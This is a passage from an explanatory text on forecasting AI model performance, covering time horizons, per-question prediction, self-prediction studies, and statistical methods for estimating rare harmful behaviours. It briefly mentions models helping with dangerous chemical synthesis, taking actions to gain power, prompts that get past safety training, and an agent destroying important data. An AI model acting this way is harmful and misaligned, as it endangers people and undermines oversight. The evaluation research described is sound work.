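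Even when the line holds across very different models, it is also of little use for comparing models with almost the same score on familiar data. Any line would give nearly the same forecast for all 100 copies of BERT described earlier, but they differed greatly on the sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

### Single questions

A model's overall accuracy gives the same probability of success for every question, easy or hard. METR's time horizon takes difficulty into account, measuring it by how long a software task takes a person. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the probability of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which this probability is 50 per cent. A forecast of success or failure is therefore no better than a coin toss for tasks at the horizon, and more informative for much shorter or longer tasks.

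Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the AIs. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curves gave more accurate probabilities than the originals for results held back from the fit. But for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, knowing the exact time does little to help predict whether a model will solve them.

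More detailed descriptions of a question can improve forecasts of whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much specialised knowledge they require. Combined with a model's past results, these ratings predicted its success on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

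A model may also be good at predicting its own performance. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, before trying a question, the probability that they could answer it. The estimates were good for questions like those in this training and partly carried over to other subjects. On new kinds of task, the probabilities were often too high or too low, so a model's confidence is least reliable where a forecaster has the fewest earlier results to check it against.

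In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They also fine-tuned a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using the first model's actual behaviour as training data. The first model predicted itself better than the second could, even after the researchers had deliberately changed its behaviour with more fine-tuning. This suggests that it was using information about itself that was not in the training examples. The method worked for simple tasks, but the researchers could not get it to work for more complex ones or for inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

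### Rare behaviour

Behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 10,000. If a random sample of n conversations contains no failures, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be about 0.03 per cent, or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

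In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast harmful answers that may be too rare to appear in it. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model will give a particular kind of harmful answer, which can be far too small for the answer to show up in testing. They then track how the highest values of p grow as they try more prompts. To do this, they convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they can extend the line to prompts far rarer than any in the test.

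Suppose one prompt in 10 has a harmful-answer probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, for a hundredfold increase in the number of prompts. On the straight line it keeps shrinking by a third each time:

| Number of prompts | Probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000000001 |
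| 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 0.002 |

A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. Yet the forecast is that, among 10 million prompts, one will get such an answer about once in 500 tries. In experiments, researchers used the method to predict rare behaviour, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

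The forecast assumes that prompts in actual use come from the same population as the test prompts. It also needs a definition of the harmful behaviour beforehand, so it can cover instructions for a known poison but not a kind of harm that nobody has imagined.

### Why averages are easier to forecast than cases

Opinion polls explain much of the success of these forecasts. A pollster does not need to know why anyone votes as they do, because a random sample resembles the population it came from. Similarly, a deterministic model has a fixed answer to every question, and if we draw n questions at random from the population its users ask, the share it gets right will be close to its share on the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two shares can differ by more than ε:

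P(difference > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If 1,000 questions are drawn at random from a larger set, a model's accuracy on them will be within 4.3 percentage points of its accuracy on the full set at least 95 per cent of the time. This holds for every possible function from questions to answers, including those with no pattern, so it holds for whichever function training produces. But the result does not show whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time may be certain to get one question right and another wrong, and someone who knows only its average accuracy cannot tell which is which.

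The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of routine questions and 40 per cent of unusual ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 89.5 per cent if a tenth of the questions are unusual, but 67.5 per cent if half are. A developer who expects the change can work out the new average from the two rates. If the new questions are of a third kind that the test never included, the old results place no limit on the model's accuracy on them.

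A large number of users does not always make the average more reliable, because their conversations may share a source of error. If an operator adds a faulty line to the system prompt, it can affect all of that operator's users at once. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and r the correlation between any two answers. The standard deviation of the share of correct answers is then

√(p(1 − p) × (r + (1 − r)/n))

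With p = 0.8 and a million independent answers, the standard deviation of the observed proportion is 0.04 percentage points. If the correlation between any two answers is only 0.01, the standard deviation is 4 points, and increasing the number of answers to a billion would not reduce it noticeably.

The average is also a poor guide when someone is searching for a failure. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past a model's safety training, a person who tries 1,000 prompts at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. Attackers do much better, because they learn from each attempt and share what they find.

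Even an accurate forecast of the failure rate may not be enough when a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose an agent carries out 10 million actions a day and one action in a million destroys important data, independently of the others. The developer can forecast about 10 such losses a day, and the number will be between 4 and 17 on roughly 97 days in 100. The chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. This is a very good statistical forecast, but the developer can't use it to tell which of the 10 million actions to stop.
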